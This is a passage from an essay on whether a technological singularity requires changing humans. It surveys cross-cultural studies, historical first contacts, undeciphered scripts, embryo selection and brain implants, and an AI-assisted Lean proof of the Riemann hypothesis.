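Visitors to an English-language website have heard a lot of recorded music, which may have helped them. In 2023, Lidya Yurdum and colleagues repeated the test with 5,143 speakers of 28 languages and with 116 people from three small societies that had little access to global media. Both groups could recognise dance songs, lullabies and healing songs, but not love songs. People can therefore recognise some kinds of song from an unfamiliar culture without being taught, though they still can't tell what the songs are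 about.

Even widespread kinds of song can disappear. ASU News' *New research suggests lullabies and dancing are not universal* (2025) reports that the anthropologists Manvir Singh, who also worked on the 2019 study, and Kim Hill found that the Northern Aché of Paraguay don't dance and don't sing to their babies. According to Nautilus' *This plaintive song is from a land without lullabies*, Aché people sing alone, the men mostly about hunting and the women mostly about loved ones who have died. Singh and Hill suggest that the Aché lost other kinds of music when epidemics and colonists killed many of them and the survivors had to move to a reservation.

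Singh told ASU News that people may still have evolved to dance and respond to lullabies, but that teaching matters far more to keeping such customs alive than he had thought. This supports the cultural view, because a society can lose, without any change in its genes, something that Brown thought every society had. But the loss has not made the Aché incomprehensible, since anyone who reads a translation can understand a woman singing about a dead relative.

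### Moral rules

In 1690 John Locke wrote that there was hardly a moral principle that some society did not reject. Curry and colleagues tested an opposing modern theory that morality is a set of ways to cooperate. They chose seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly, and respecting property. Then they read 3,460 paragraphs about 60 societies and recorded whether people thought each behaviour good or bad.

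People approved of the behaviour in 961 of the 962 observations. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid of the owner. But seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk described respect for property.

The result is less complete than 961 out of 962 suggests. On average, Curry and colleagues found evidence for only 4.4 of the seven behaviours (about 63%) in each of the 60 societies. The missing evidence doesn't show disapproval, since ethnographers may not have written about those behaviours. The method also made approval easy to find, because the mere phrase "property rights" counted as approval. The two sets of initial ratings agreed poorly about fairness, with a score of 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

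Two peoples could approve of all seven behaviours and still disagree about whether a man should hide his brother from the police, or whether foreigners' property deserves respect. Helping one's family included avenging a dead relative, and helping one's group included going to war. A visitor might find a people's customs appalling but would usually recognise the reasons for them. This suggests that unaltered descendants could at least explain their moral rules to us, even if we could not have predicted them.

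### Faces

The dispute about facial expressions is less settled. In the late 1960s, the American psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen worked with the Fore, a people of the New Guinea highlands. They tested 189 adults and 130 children, choosing people who had seen no films, spoke neither English nor Pidgin, and had never worked for a white person. Each person heard a short story and picked the photograph that matched it. In one story, a man alone in his house without a weapon sees a wild pig in the doorway.

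Most people picked the face that Americans would pick. They did best with happiness but often failed to tell fear from surprise. Ekman and Friesen also filmed Fore people acting out the stories, and American students who watched the films made a similar mistake. The psychologists concluded in 1971 that particular expressions go with particular emotions in every culture.

Critics objected that choosing from two or three photographs makes agreement look stronger than it is, because people can reject the wrong faces without being sure of the right one. Translators may also have given hints. In a study published in 2016, Carlos Crivelli and colleagues tested 68 children and teenagers in the Trobriand Islands, also part of Papua New Guinea, and 113 in Spain. They showed five faces and asked which person felt a given emotion. The Spanish group gave the expected answer in 83% to 100% of trials,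 depending on the emotion. The Trobrianders gave it in 58% of trials for happiness, but only 7% to 46% for the other emotions.

In another experiment by Crivelli's team, participants were asked which face was threatening. Spanish teenagers chose a scowl, while Trobrianders chose the wide-eyed, gasping face that Europeans take to show fear. Maria Gendron and colleagues had already found in 2014 that Himba villagers, allowed to sort photographs freely, did not make the piles that Ekman's theory predicts. They often described what a person was doing, such as laughing or looking, rather than what the person felt.

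A 2021 study suggests more similarity in how people use their faces. Alan Cowen and colleagues trained a program to recognise 16 expressions and ran it on six million online videos from 144 countries. Each expression tended to appear in similar situations, such as weddings or fireworks, in all parts of the world. But people who upload videos have seen many of the same films, and English speakers in India had labelled the expressions used to train the program.

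Smiles probably mean much the same everywhere, but this is less certain for expressions of fear and anger. Any differences matter more when nobody is there to explain them. They need not prevent people from understanding one another, because a Trobriander could explain the gasping face to a Spaniard in a sentence.

### The Fuegians on the *Beagle*

In December 1832, Charles Darwin landed from HMS *Beagle* in Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, and met a group of its inhabitants. He wrote in his *Journal of Researches* (1839) that he could not have believed how great the difference was between "savage and civilized man". He also wrote that one could hardly believe that others he saw in a canoe were "fellow-creatures, and inhabitants of the same world".

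Three other Fuegians had come with him on the ship. The captain, Robert FitzRoy, had taken four people to England in 1830, some of them as hostages after a theft. One died there of smallpox. The others, whom the crew called York Minster, Jemmy Button and Fuegia Basket, went to school near London and met the king. Jemmy was about 14 when FitzRoy took him, and Fuegia was about nine. Darwin noticed that Jemmy liked gloves and polished shoes. When Darwin was seasick, Jemmy came and pitied him.

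Nearly forty years later, in *The Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin recalled his constant surprise at how closely the three Fuegians aboard the *Beagle* resembled the crew "in disposition and in most of our mental faculties". He wrote that they had lived in England for "some years", but they had been there little more than one. They had inherited their bodies and brains from the people who seemed so foreign to him on the beach, so one year of contact had removed much of the strangeness.

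Darwin's account has a colonial bias. He ranked the Fuegians among "the lowest barbarians" and judged the three by how far they had come to resemble the English. He also thought the Fuegians' language hardly deserved to be called articulate. The missionary Thomas Bridges, who later lived among Jemmy's people, the Yahgan, compiled a dictionary of their language with about 32,000 words. Much of the strangeness Darwin saw on the beach therefore came from his own ignorance.

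Darwin's prejudice also makes part of his evidence stronger. He expected the Fuegians' minds to be very different from English minds, so he had no reason to invent a likeness. But three people are a tiny sample, and two of them were young enough to learn a language easily. The Fuegians also did most of the learning, since Darwin did not spend a year with a Yahgan family to learn how they saw the English.

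When the *Beagle* returned in 1834, Jemmy was thin and wore only a piece of blanket, but he ate with a knife and fork as neatly as before. FitzRoy offered to take him back to England. Jemmy, who had married, said no, which the English had not expected. He had understood both ways of life well enough to choose between them.

### First contact in New Guinea

About a million people lived in the mountains of central New Guinea, but until 1930 outsiders believed the area was almost empty. That year, the Australian gold prospector Michael Leahy walked into the highlands with another Australian, Michael Dwyer, and carriers from the coast. In *The Land That Time Forgot* (1937), Leahy described the relief in camp when some highlanders appeared with armed men in front and women behind, carrying sugar cane. Ewunga, who led the carriers, told him at once there would be no fight, because people who meant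 to attack would not bring their women.

Ewunga was right, though he had never met these people. He could predict their behaviour because he knew what people everywhere tend to protect. Leahy wrote that an old man touched him to find out whether he was real, and that the visitors were soon all "jabbering at once", though he could not understand a word of it.

The highlanders told their side about fifty years later in *First Contact*, a 1983 documentary and later book by Bob Connolly and Robin Anderson. Many had thought the white men were the returned spirits of dead relatives, and they looked for evidence. One man hid to see where a stranger relieved himself, and people who went to look afterwards found that the stranger's excrement smelled like their own. Women who slept with the strangers also reported that they were men. The highlanders' first theory was wrong, but they tested it sensibly,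 and a modern reader can follow their reasoning.

Leahy's record needs as much caution as Darwin's. He was looking for gold on other people's land, he and his companions shot highlanders dead in several clashes, and he had reason to present the killings as self-defence. Highlanders give their side in the film, but they were recalling events from half a century earlier, after decades of missions and colonial government, and the film's Australian makers chose what to include.

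Brown thinks even two societies as different as these can be informative. The film uses footage that the prospectors shot at the time. He sees much in common between the two groups that they could hardly have borrowed from each other, because their ancestors had probably been separate for around 50,000 years. The two peoples had developed very different technologies and religions, yet within weeks of meeting they were trading shells for pigs.

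But the highlands had some contact with the outside world. Seashells from the coast had reached them through many intermediaries, and the sweet potato, which comes from South America, had become a main crop a few centuries earlier. Surveys have a related weakness, which anthropologists call Galton's problem. Two neighbouring societies that share a custom may have copied it from each other or inherited it from a common ancestor, so they do not count as two independent cases. Mehr's and Curry's teams both used a sample of 60 societies designed to reduce this problem, but no sample can remove it, because all living people share fairly recent ancestors.

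The surveys also depend on what ethnographers could understand and thought worth writing down. The comparisons are good evidence about people who separated for 50,000 years with simple technology, but much weaker evidence about the far future. If none of 60 independent societies lacked some trait, we could be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of societies like them lack it. But the sample would be a poor guide to societies that had spent a thousand years with machines doing most of their thinking, because it included none.

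### Writing that nobody can read

A highlander could communicate with a stranger by pointing at a shell and then at a pig, but the writers of ancient texts can't point at things for us, and sharing their biology helps us understand them less than one might expect. The Minoans of Crete used a script called Linear A from about 1800 to 1450 BC. Scholars can sound out many of its words because it shares many signs with the later script Linear B, which Michael Ventris deciphered in 1952. Ventris succeeded partly because Linear B records an early form of Greek. The language of Linear A seems to have no known close relative, and by 2025 nobody had produced a reading that convinced most specialists.

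One of the few words they understand is *ku-ro*. It appears at the end of lists, followed by a number that equals the sum of the numbers above it, so it must mean "total". Readers can still follow the arithmetic, though most of the rest is lost, because they can check the sums.

The Indus script, which people in what are now Pakistan and India used more than 4,000 years ago, is harder to decipher. Its inscriptions average only about five signs, and some researchers doubt that it records a language. In January 2025, the chief minister of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu offered a million dollars to anyone who could decipher it.

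We lack long texts, a known related language, or a bilingual inscription like the Rosetta Stone, so these failures are not evidence that the writers had minds unlike ours. A Minoan clerk could probably teach a modern visitor to read Linear A in a few months. But the scripts do show that shared biology doesn't keep people intelligible once nobody is left to teach their writing. Our descendants are in some ways harder to understand than the Minoans, because we have no texts from them at all.

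### A warning for 10,000 years

In the early 1990s, the US government planned to bury waste from nuclear weapons production in a salt bed about 650 metres under the desert near Carlsbad, New Mexico, and asked how to warn people who might live 10,000 years from now about it. Sandia National Laboratories, which advised on the site, brought together 13 experts in two teams, including anthropologists, linguists, an artist and the astronomer Frank Drake. Kathleen Trauth, Stephen Hora and Robert Guzowski published the results in 1993.

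To avoid relying on one kind of message, the teams planned information in levels, from a sign that people had built something there, through a warning of danger, to a full explanation of the waste. One team wanted the shape of the site to convey the warning without words, so that visitors would understand that "this place is not a place of honor". Its designs included a field of huge stone thorns, and it also proposed carving faces that showed horror and sickness.

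These designs assume that future visitors will still have bodies that sharp objects can hurt, still dislike pain and illness, and still recognise both in another person's face. Visitors will also be curious, which is both a help and a danger, because a frightening monument may attract the people it is meant to keep away. Robbers broke into many Egyptian tombs despite the curses on some of them.

Crivelli's experiments make the carved faces look less reliable than Ekman's did. Visitors who read faces as the Trobrianders did might take a horrified face for a threatening one. That might still keep them away, but they would expect an enemy rather than poison in the ground.

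The experts trusted culture much less. They expected languages to change or die and symbols to lose their meaning, so one proposal was to carve the warning in the six official languages of the United Nations and in Navajo, with space for later people to add their own. The linguist Morris Swadesh once estimated that a language keeps about 86% of its hundred most basic words over a thousand years. Linguists have criticised his method, but it gives a rough idea of the problem. After 10,000 years, the share left would be

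0.86¹⁰ ≈ 0.22,

or about 22 words in a hundred. Pictures have their own difficulty, because readers may follow them in the wrong order. A series in which a healthy man digs and then falls ill would, in reverse, show a sick man whom digging had cured.

Future people might also understand a warning and dismiss it. An earlier group of experts, imagining how people might come to dig at the site, described a society in 2091 in which women held power and regarded twentieth-century science as male arrogance. Its miners saw the markers and ignored them. The scenario reflects a good deal of the experts' own worries, but culture can indeed change what people believe and whom they trust long before it makes a message unreadable.

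The project is a limited test of the cultural view. It is meant to make us understandable to our descendants, while the view concerns whether we could understand them. Its message is also extremely simple, and nobody will know for a very long time whether it worked.

The semiotician Thomas Sebeok had suggested a different approach in a 1984 report for the US government. He thought each generation should renew the message for the next few, with the help of rituals, legends and a permanent group of experts that he called an "atomic priesthood". As in the chain between Latin and Italian, there would always be a living teacher, which would avoid the problem of Linear A. But the priesthood would have to last about twice as long as writing has existed.

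## How far technology can now change the human brain

Companies already sell tests that rank embryos by expected intelligence, and surgeons have put devices that read brain signals into more than a hundred people. These technologies have had only small effects on thinking so far. Technology may yet change human bodies and brains much more, and if a singularity requires such changes, it cannot happen without them.

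### Choosing between embryos

In IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs in a laboratory and usually place one embryo in the womb. Parents can use a polygenic score, a weighted sum of genetic variants, to decide which one. Akbari and colleagues calculated the same kind of score for ancient people.

The embryos of one couple are siblings, so the genetic score used to choose among them has to predict differences between siblings. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that social advantages looked like genetic effects in some early studies, because those studies picked up variants that were common in well-off families. A score based on such studies may predict differences between strangers but be much worse at predicting which of two brothers will do better.

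Suppose that a score accounts for 10% of the variance in IQ, and that half of this lies within families. IQ has a standard deviation of 15, so the predicted IQs of one couple's embryos have a standard deviation of

15 × √0.05 ≈ 3.4 points.

The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing the best of ten embryos would therefore add about 5 IQ points.

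Better scores now exist. Researchers at a company that sells embryo screening tested theirs on 4,642 pairs of British siblings who had taken a short reasoning test. Within families, one extra standard deviation in the score went with 0.355 of a standard deviation in the test result. The test takes only a few minutes and is not very reliable, and when the researchers corrected for this, the figure rose to 0.456. That is equivalent to a score that explains about 21% of the variance instead of 10%, and the gain from the best of ten embryos becomes

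1.54 × 15 × 0.456 × √0.5 ≈ 7.4 points.

Without the correction, the figure is 5.8 points. The company has kept its exact method secret, so outsiders can't rebuild the score, but the score gave a similar result in 736 pairs of American children. It was about a third weaker in African American children because its makers built it from genetic data from people with European ancestry.

Most parents would gain less than this. According to *Embryo Screening for Polygenic Disease Risk*, a typical IVF cycle can produce four or five viable embryos, not ten. The best of five would be about 5.6 points above average, and if it failed to implant, the parents would have to use one with a lower score. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019) put the average gain at about 2.5 points, using the polygenic scores available at the time. For a service from the company Heliospect,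 *How to Make Superbabies* gives a range of 3 to 7 points, depending mainly on the number of embryos.

These are averages, and a single family could easily be disappointed. If the IQs of full siblings have a standard deviation of 11 points, most of the difference between siblings comes from factors not captured by the score. Each of the nine rejected embryos would then have roughly a 30% chance of developing into a child with a higher IQ than the chosen one.

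Polygenic scores for disease have similar limits. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing* found that scores for breast cancer risk usually differed only modestly between embryos. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* reports that professional societies consider such screening unready for clinical use. The first children whose parents selected them as embryos for a high intelligence score are still very young, so nobody can yet compare the predictions with adult test results.

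### Selecting again and again

*Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), by Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the best-known estimates of what embryo selection could eventually do. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the paper, reports that they assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points among a couple's embryos. By the arithmetic above, that spread requires a score that explains half of the variance in IQ, more than twice what the best score explains now.

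| Embryos to choose from | Best embryo's lead, in standard deviations | Gain with the best current score | Gain on Shulman and Bostrom's assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.6 points | 8.7 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.4 points | 11.5 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 12.1 points | 18.8 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 15.7 points | 24.3 points |

Choosing from a hundred times as many embryos only about doubles the gain. Shulman and Bostrom therefore expected the effects of selection alone to be "likely not drastic" over 50 years. They thought much larger changes were possible if scientists could make eggs and sperm from stem cells. A laboratory could then choose the best embryos, grow eggs and sperm from their cells within about six months, combine these to make new embryos, and choose again, repeating this for many generations before anyone was born. They estimated a gain of under 65 IQ points from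 five rounds of choosing the best embryo in ten, and under 130 from ten rounds.

These larger figures are extrapolations well beyond what researchers have observed. On a bell curve, only about one person in 75 billion would have an IQ of 200, so no test could measure it. The estimates also assume that the effects of variants keep adding up in combinations that no living person has. But even half the predicted gain would produce people at or beyond the present upper limit, which is what the altered-mind view requires. A reader commenting on *SRG 4*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, pointed out that even someone three standard deviations above von Neumann could not be an expert in every field, because they would not have enough time to learn them all.

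Nobody can yet do iterated embryo selection in humans. In 2016, Japanese researchers raised healthy mice from eggs made from skin cells, but *Female Reproductive System Assembloids in Health and Disease* reports that scientists have not yet made working human eggs or sperm this way. *Iterated embryo selection* cites a median forecast of 2033 for the first birth from such cells. If a laboratory began then and completed five rounds of selection, the resulting children would reach adulthood in the late 2050s. Faster research, including research by AI, could bring the start forward, but a child would still need about twenty years to become an adult.

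### Editing genes and taking drugs

Gene editing might avoid the need for large numbers of embryos, since a doctor could change the variants in one embryo directly. But intelligence depends on so many variants that each matters very little. Suppose that 10,000 variants, all equally common and equally strong, account for 35% of the variance in IQ. One extra copy of a helpful variant would then add

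15 × √(0.35 ÷ (10,000 × 0.5)) ≈ 0.13 points.

Raising IQ by ten points would take about 80 successful gene edits. Researchers would also need to know which variants cause differences in IQ, because a polygenic score can predict IQ from variants that have no effect themselves but tend to be inherited with ones that do.

de Araujo (2020), in *The Ethics of Genetic Cognitive Enhancement*, describes two further risks. An editing tool may cut the genome in the wrong place, and it may change some of an embryo's cells but not others. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV, and scientists around the world condemned him. In 2025 American doctors treated a baby with a rare liver disease using an editor designed for his own mutation. That was a remarkable success, but it corrected one error in liver cells, and he will not pass the correction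 on to his children.

Drugs are much easier to try, but their effects are small. In 2020, Carl Roberts and colleagues combined the results of 47 studies of healthy adults. Modafinil, a drug for sleep disorders, improved performance on mental tests by about 0.12 of a standard deviation. Methylphenidate, a treatment for attention disorders, improved it by 0.21, and amphetamine had no clear effect. On the scale of an IQ test, these gains would be about two points for modafinil and three for methylphenidate, and they disappear when the drug wears off.

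In a 2023 study, Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave 40 healthy people these three drugs and asked them to pack a bag with the most valuable set of items that stayed under a weight limit. People on the drugs worked longer and tried more combinations, but their moves were less useful and they did no better overall. This suggests that increasing people's motivation may not help much with hard problems unless they also think better.

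### Implants that read the brain

A brain-computer interface records electrical signals from the brain, and a program turns them into commands. 脑机新声's *中国脑机接口植入患者人数已达120人* (2026), a Chinese trade report, counts about 120 people in China who have had such an implant for more than a month. The American company Neuralink had 21 trial participants in January 2026, and its competitor Synchron had implanted its device in ten people by November 2025. In March 2026 China's regulator became the first in the world to approve such an implant for sale. The approved implant lets people with injured spinal cords grip objects by controlling an air-powered glove.

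Vance's *The Merge* describes the hope of Neuralink's founder, Elon Musk, that implants will eventually let humans and machines merge. The company's present aims are medical. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists studies of device control for people with paralysis, speech for people who have lost it, and sight for people with severely impaired vision. In July 2026 the company showed a participant steering an electric wheelchair by thought. 钛媒体's *420亿估值背后* (2026) treats this as a sign that the method works, but not that it is ready for general medical use.

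Brain implants can now decode attempted speech, but the best-known published results are well below the usual talking speed of around 150 words per minute. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues decoded the attempted speech of a woman with the nerve disease ALS at 62 words per minute, with about one word in four wrong. In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues got 97.5% of words right for a man with the same disease, at about 32 words per minute. Moran (2026), in *Brain implants are beginning to move from science fiction into clinical trials*, describes progress more favorably, writing that implants are restoring communication "at speeds approaching natural conversation". Neuralink's first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, controlled a cursor at about 8 bits per second, slightly slower than a healthy person with a mouse.

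For someone who can't move or speak, this is an enormous improvement. It doesn't change how well they think, and a healthy person would gain nothing from an implant that works more slowly than a mouth or a hand. Memory is probably where implants have come closest to improving thought. In 2018 Youssef Ezzyat and colleagues studied 25 epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains. A program learned to recognise when a patient was about to fail to store a word, and stimulated the brain at that moment. With this stimulation, patients remembered about 15% more words. But epilepsy often damages memory, so this may have been a partial repair. No implant seems to have made a healthy person reason better in a trial.

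Kurzweil's merger would also require sending large amounts of information into the brain. Neuralink's planned implant for blind people, Blindsight, would turn a camera's images into pulses that stimulate the visual cortex, so that the user sees spots of light. Musk said on 3 December 2026 that the first human operation was imminent (zhangguanghua, 2026, *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon*). A similar device with a different sensor might one day give people a sense that no human has had. That would affect whether we could imagine being them, whereas spots of light that stand in for ordinary sight would not.

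Bostrom doubted that interfaces would lead to superintelligence. As *SRG 4* summarises him, the surgery is risky and our senses already bring in information very well. A reader's eyes can deliver a page much faster than the reader can understand it, so a faster connection would not speed up understanding. He also thought people could not download knowledge from one another, because each brain stores concepts in its own way. His argument is strong against implants that only carry information. It is weaker against an implant that did some of the thinking, as in Kurzweil's plan, but nobody has built one.

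Deep brain stimulation, an older kind of implant that sends pulses into the brain to treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease, may already change minds in another way. Brennan (2023), in *Weak transhumanism*, cites research in which some recipients acquired new dispositions, felt unlike themselves, and wondered whether a new trait came from them or from the device. These people are no cleverer than before. But if engineers learned to produce such changes on purpose, they could alter what people want without raising their intelligence. That might make people stranger to us than ten extra IQ points would.

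### Whether small changes count against either view

The best current method might give a child a one-time gain of about seven IQ points, while the Flynn effect added about 30 points in a century without biological engineering. This comparison somewhat understates the method's value, because much of the Flynn effect may not have been a gain in general intelligence, and a child could pass on part of a genetic gain. Small average gains can also have large effects on a population. If every child gained 7.4 points, the share of people with IQs above 145 would more than quadruple, from about 0.14% to 0.61%. Science might advance faster as a result, but these people would still have ordinary human minds.

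Someone who holds that a singularity requires human change can accept all this and conclude that no singularity is near by this route. Vinge seems to have thought that biology could not go very far. In his 2010 notes on intelligence amplification, he wrote that "biological life doesn't have legs". An opponent will say that a definition is too strict if it rules out a singularity when everything about human life has changed except people themselves. The two sides disagree about what should count as a singularity, so the size of present enhancements can't settle the question. But the small size of those enhancements does make the requirement harder to defend, since its defenders may have to deny for decades that any upheaval, however large, is a singularity.

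Anyone who argues that a singularity requires change in humans needs to say how much change would be enough. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), the philosopher Nicholas Agar distinguishes moderate from radical enhancement. Moderate enhancement keeps a person's abilities within the range that is "currently possible" for humans, or only slightly above it. Radical enhancement takes them far beyond that range. A review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* gives some of his examples, such as running a marathon in fifteen minutes or living for a thousand years. By this standard, everything technology can now do to human intelligence is moderate.

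Agar asks which enhancements people should want, not what a singularity is. He accepts some moderate enhancements and rejects radical ones, partly because he thinks radically enhanced people would lose interest in their earlier lives. He admits that the boundary is vague. That alone isn't a serious problem, since some people are clearly tall even though there is no exact height at which a person becomes tall.

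The word "currently" is more of a problem, because whether an enhancement counts as radical depends on whose abilities it is compared with. Brennan imagines a society that enhances itself moderately, waits until the new abilities are normal, and then enhances itself moderately again. After enough generations, its members would be radically enhanced by our standards, though no generation had taken a radical step by its own standards. Brennan presents this as a safer way to reach radical enhancement. He adds that some changes would have to come before birth or in early childhood, so that nobody experienced a radical change from their own starting point.

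The Notre Dame reviewer objects that computers have already extended human intellectual abilities far beyond what was possible in the eighteenth century. This objection holds only if tools count as part of a person's abilities. Brennan sets tools aside and considers changes to people themselves, which the human-change requirement also concerns.

There is good reason to keep the baseline fixed at today's unaltered people, because the question about a singularity is whether *we* could understand our descendants. Brennan's gradual path would then lead to radical enhancement, however ordinary each step felt. But we would still have to choose the point at which enhancement becomes radical. Bess (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence, Bioenhancement, and the Singularity*, writes that people enhanced beyond "a certain threshold" may no longer be clearly human, but does not say where it is. The highest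 human score so far would be a poor choice, because a person just above it would differ from the previous record holder about as much as one record holder differs from the next.

Another of Agar's worries suggests a better threshold. He fears that radically enhanced scientists would develop theories that unenhanced scientists accepted as correct but could not understand. That threshold would mark a real difference between minds, like the one between Nagel's permanent nine-year-olds and the adults who try to teach them relativity. Nobody knows how many IQ points it would take to reach it, but it would probably come sooner in physics than in conversations about personal matters such as marriage.

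## Machines that outperform unaltered people

In November 2026, number theorists had a proof that they accepted as correct but could not yet understand, which is close to the position Agar feared for unenhanced scientists. An AI working with one unenhanced mathematician had produced it. Machine abilities now improve from month to month while human biology stays the same, so present AI is a good test of whether a singularity requires changes in humans.

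### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859 while studying how prime numbers thin out. It says that all the important zeros of a certain function, the zeta function, lie on a single line. If they do, then π(x), the number of primes up to x, stays close to a smooth estimate called li(x):

|π(x) − li(x)| < √x · ln(x) ÷ 8π, for every x from 2,657 up.

For example, the estimated number of primes up to a trillion is about 37.6 billion, and if the hypothesis is true, the error is less than 1.1 million.

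On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's model, Claude. He published it only in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) gives its length as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that a prose version Alpöge drafted with Claude ran past 250,000 pages, and that he decided not to publish it. Alpöge had chosen the general approach, but *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as admitting that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

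People can know that the proof is correct without reading it. Lean has a small core program, the kernel, which accepts a step only if it follows by fixed logical rules. The day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement, and several separately written checkers had accepted the whole proof. One checker took less than 28 minutes, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). A person who read one line a minute for eight hours a day would need 99 years to read the proof.

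Five days later Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that both proofs passed all his checks. The same reader could finish the new one in about five months. The first version of an explanation can evidently be more than 200 times longer than it needs to be, so even if a superhuman mind's first explanation were too long to read in one lifetime, a person might be able to read a shortened version.

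### Knowing that it is true and knowing why

Even reading every line of the proof would not be enough to understand it. Kevin Buzzard, a leading figure in computer-checked mathematics, said in late November that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

Mathematicians do know the outline. Naskręcki's *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides the argument into three stages:

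1. A certain combination of sums over the primes never rises above x^(1/2 + 9ε), however small ε is, anywhere in certain stretches from Y to Y^(3/2). Such stretches exist as far out as one likes.
2. A zero to the right of Riemann's line would push the sums through that ceiling, so there are no zeros to the right.
3. The zeros come in pairs that mirror each other across the line, so there are none to the left either.

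The second and third stages use familiar methods. Almost all the difficulty is in the first, which needs chains of about √x "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Maier reports that Alpöge credits Claude with the idea of using such a chain in place of a tool that mathematicians have for an easier version of the problem but not for whole numbers.

Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with three AI systems, shows how far people had got two days after the announcement. It deduces the hypothesis from the ceiling, then reduces the ceiling to thirteen further claims, none of which it proves outright. In the Czech news item *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, miho describes two longer accounts that followed, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages. Both were written largely by AI, and miho says that no independent person had fully reviewed them. *On a complete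 written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also appeared at about that time. On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a lecture theatre in Cambridge to hear Jack Thorne explain the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. The next day, Holtz (2026) gave a short derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* but left one essential arithmetic bound unproved.

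Two weeks is a short time to learn a hard proof, so none of this shows that people can't understand it. A result from October suggests that people can sometimes understand a machine's proof almost at once. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle in which you set n switches on or off to meet a list of conditions, each involving three switches. Trying all 2ⁿ settings is hopeless for large n, and the hypothesis was that every method needs at least about 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI's AI refuted it by finding a method whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

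Machines found both results and checked the proofs, but people simplified one proof within days and were still working through the other weeks later. The mathematics probably explains the difference. A refutation of this kind needs only one method that works, which people can analyse and improve, whereas the Riemann proof draws on many specialised theories, and few people know all of them. We therefore can't infer much about whether humans can follow an argument from the fact that an AI found it.

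An unreadable proof isn't evidence of a superhuman mind either. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check more than 1,800 cases. Fifty years later nobody has found a proof that a person could check by hand, but no one thinks the 1976 computer was cleverer than its users. Claude, by contrast, contributed ideas as well as calculations.

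The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede would say that something is missing even when every check has passed. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they argue that people value proofs because they can grasp them, share them and check them without trusting anyone. The mathematician Henry Cohn gives a practical reason to agree. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), he says that people who lack understanding cannot even work out which answers they need.

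These are good reasons to want an explanation, but the Riemann hypothesis is proved even without one. An attempt from the same month shows that a readable argument can still be wrong. McBurnett describes a 940-page argument for the hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo wrote without AI. About ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed, as well as a crucial step that was equivalent to the hypothesis.

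### Learning from chess and Go programs

Yates (2026) suggests in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37". In March 2016, the program AlphaGo played the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game in which players surround territory with stones. AlphaGo's Move 37 in the second game looked like a mistake to many experts, but AlphaGo won the game. Go players have since had ten years to learn from machines, so their record is a better guide than two weeks of evidence from number theory.

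Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a modern program to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. In 2023 they reported that play became better and more original after superhuman programs arrived, the change that Clark cited. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues studied 25,033 games that 1,242 professionals played before and after a strong program became freely available. Players made fewer errors afterwards, their worst mistakes were less serious, and young players gained most.

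The improvement was largest early in the game, which suggests that players partly memorised good openings. The program that judged their play was also much like the ones they had studied, so copying a program's habits would raise a player's score almost automatically. But players also learned some general ideas. For example, professionals now often invade deep in an opponent's corner near the start of a game, which teachers used to tell beginners not to do.

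An experiment with chess players tested more directly whether people can learn a machine's ideas. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, had taught itself chess by playing against itself, with no human games to learn from. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked inside its neural network for ideas that human players lacked. They compared the network's activity z⁺ on a line of play that AlphaZero preferred with its activity z⁻ on one that it rejected. They then searched for a simple direction v, a set of weights on the network's artificial neurons, such that

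v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

at each step of the two lines. Such a direction counted as a possible concept. The team kept the concepts that a weaker network could learn from examples and that were unlike patterns in human games.

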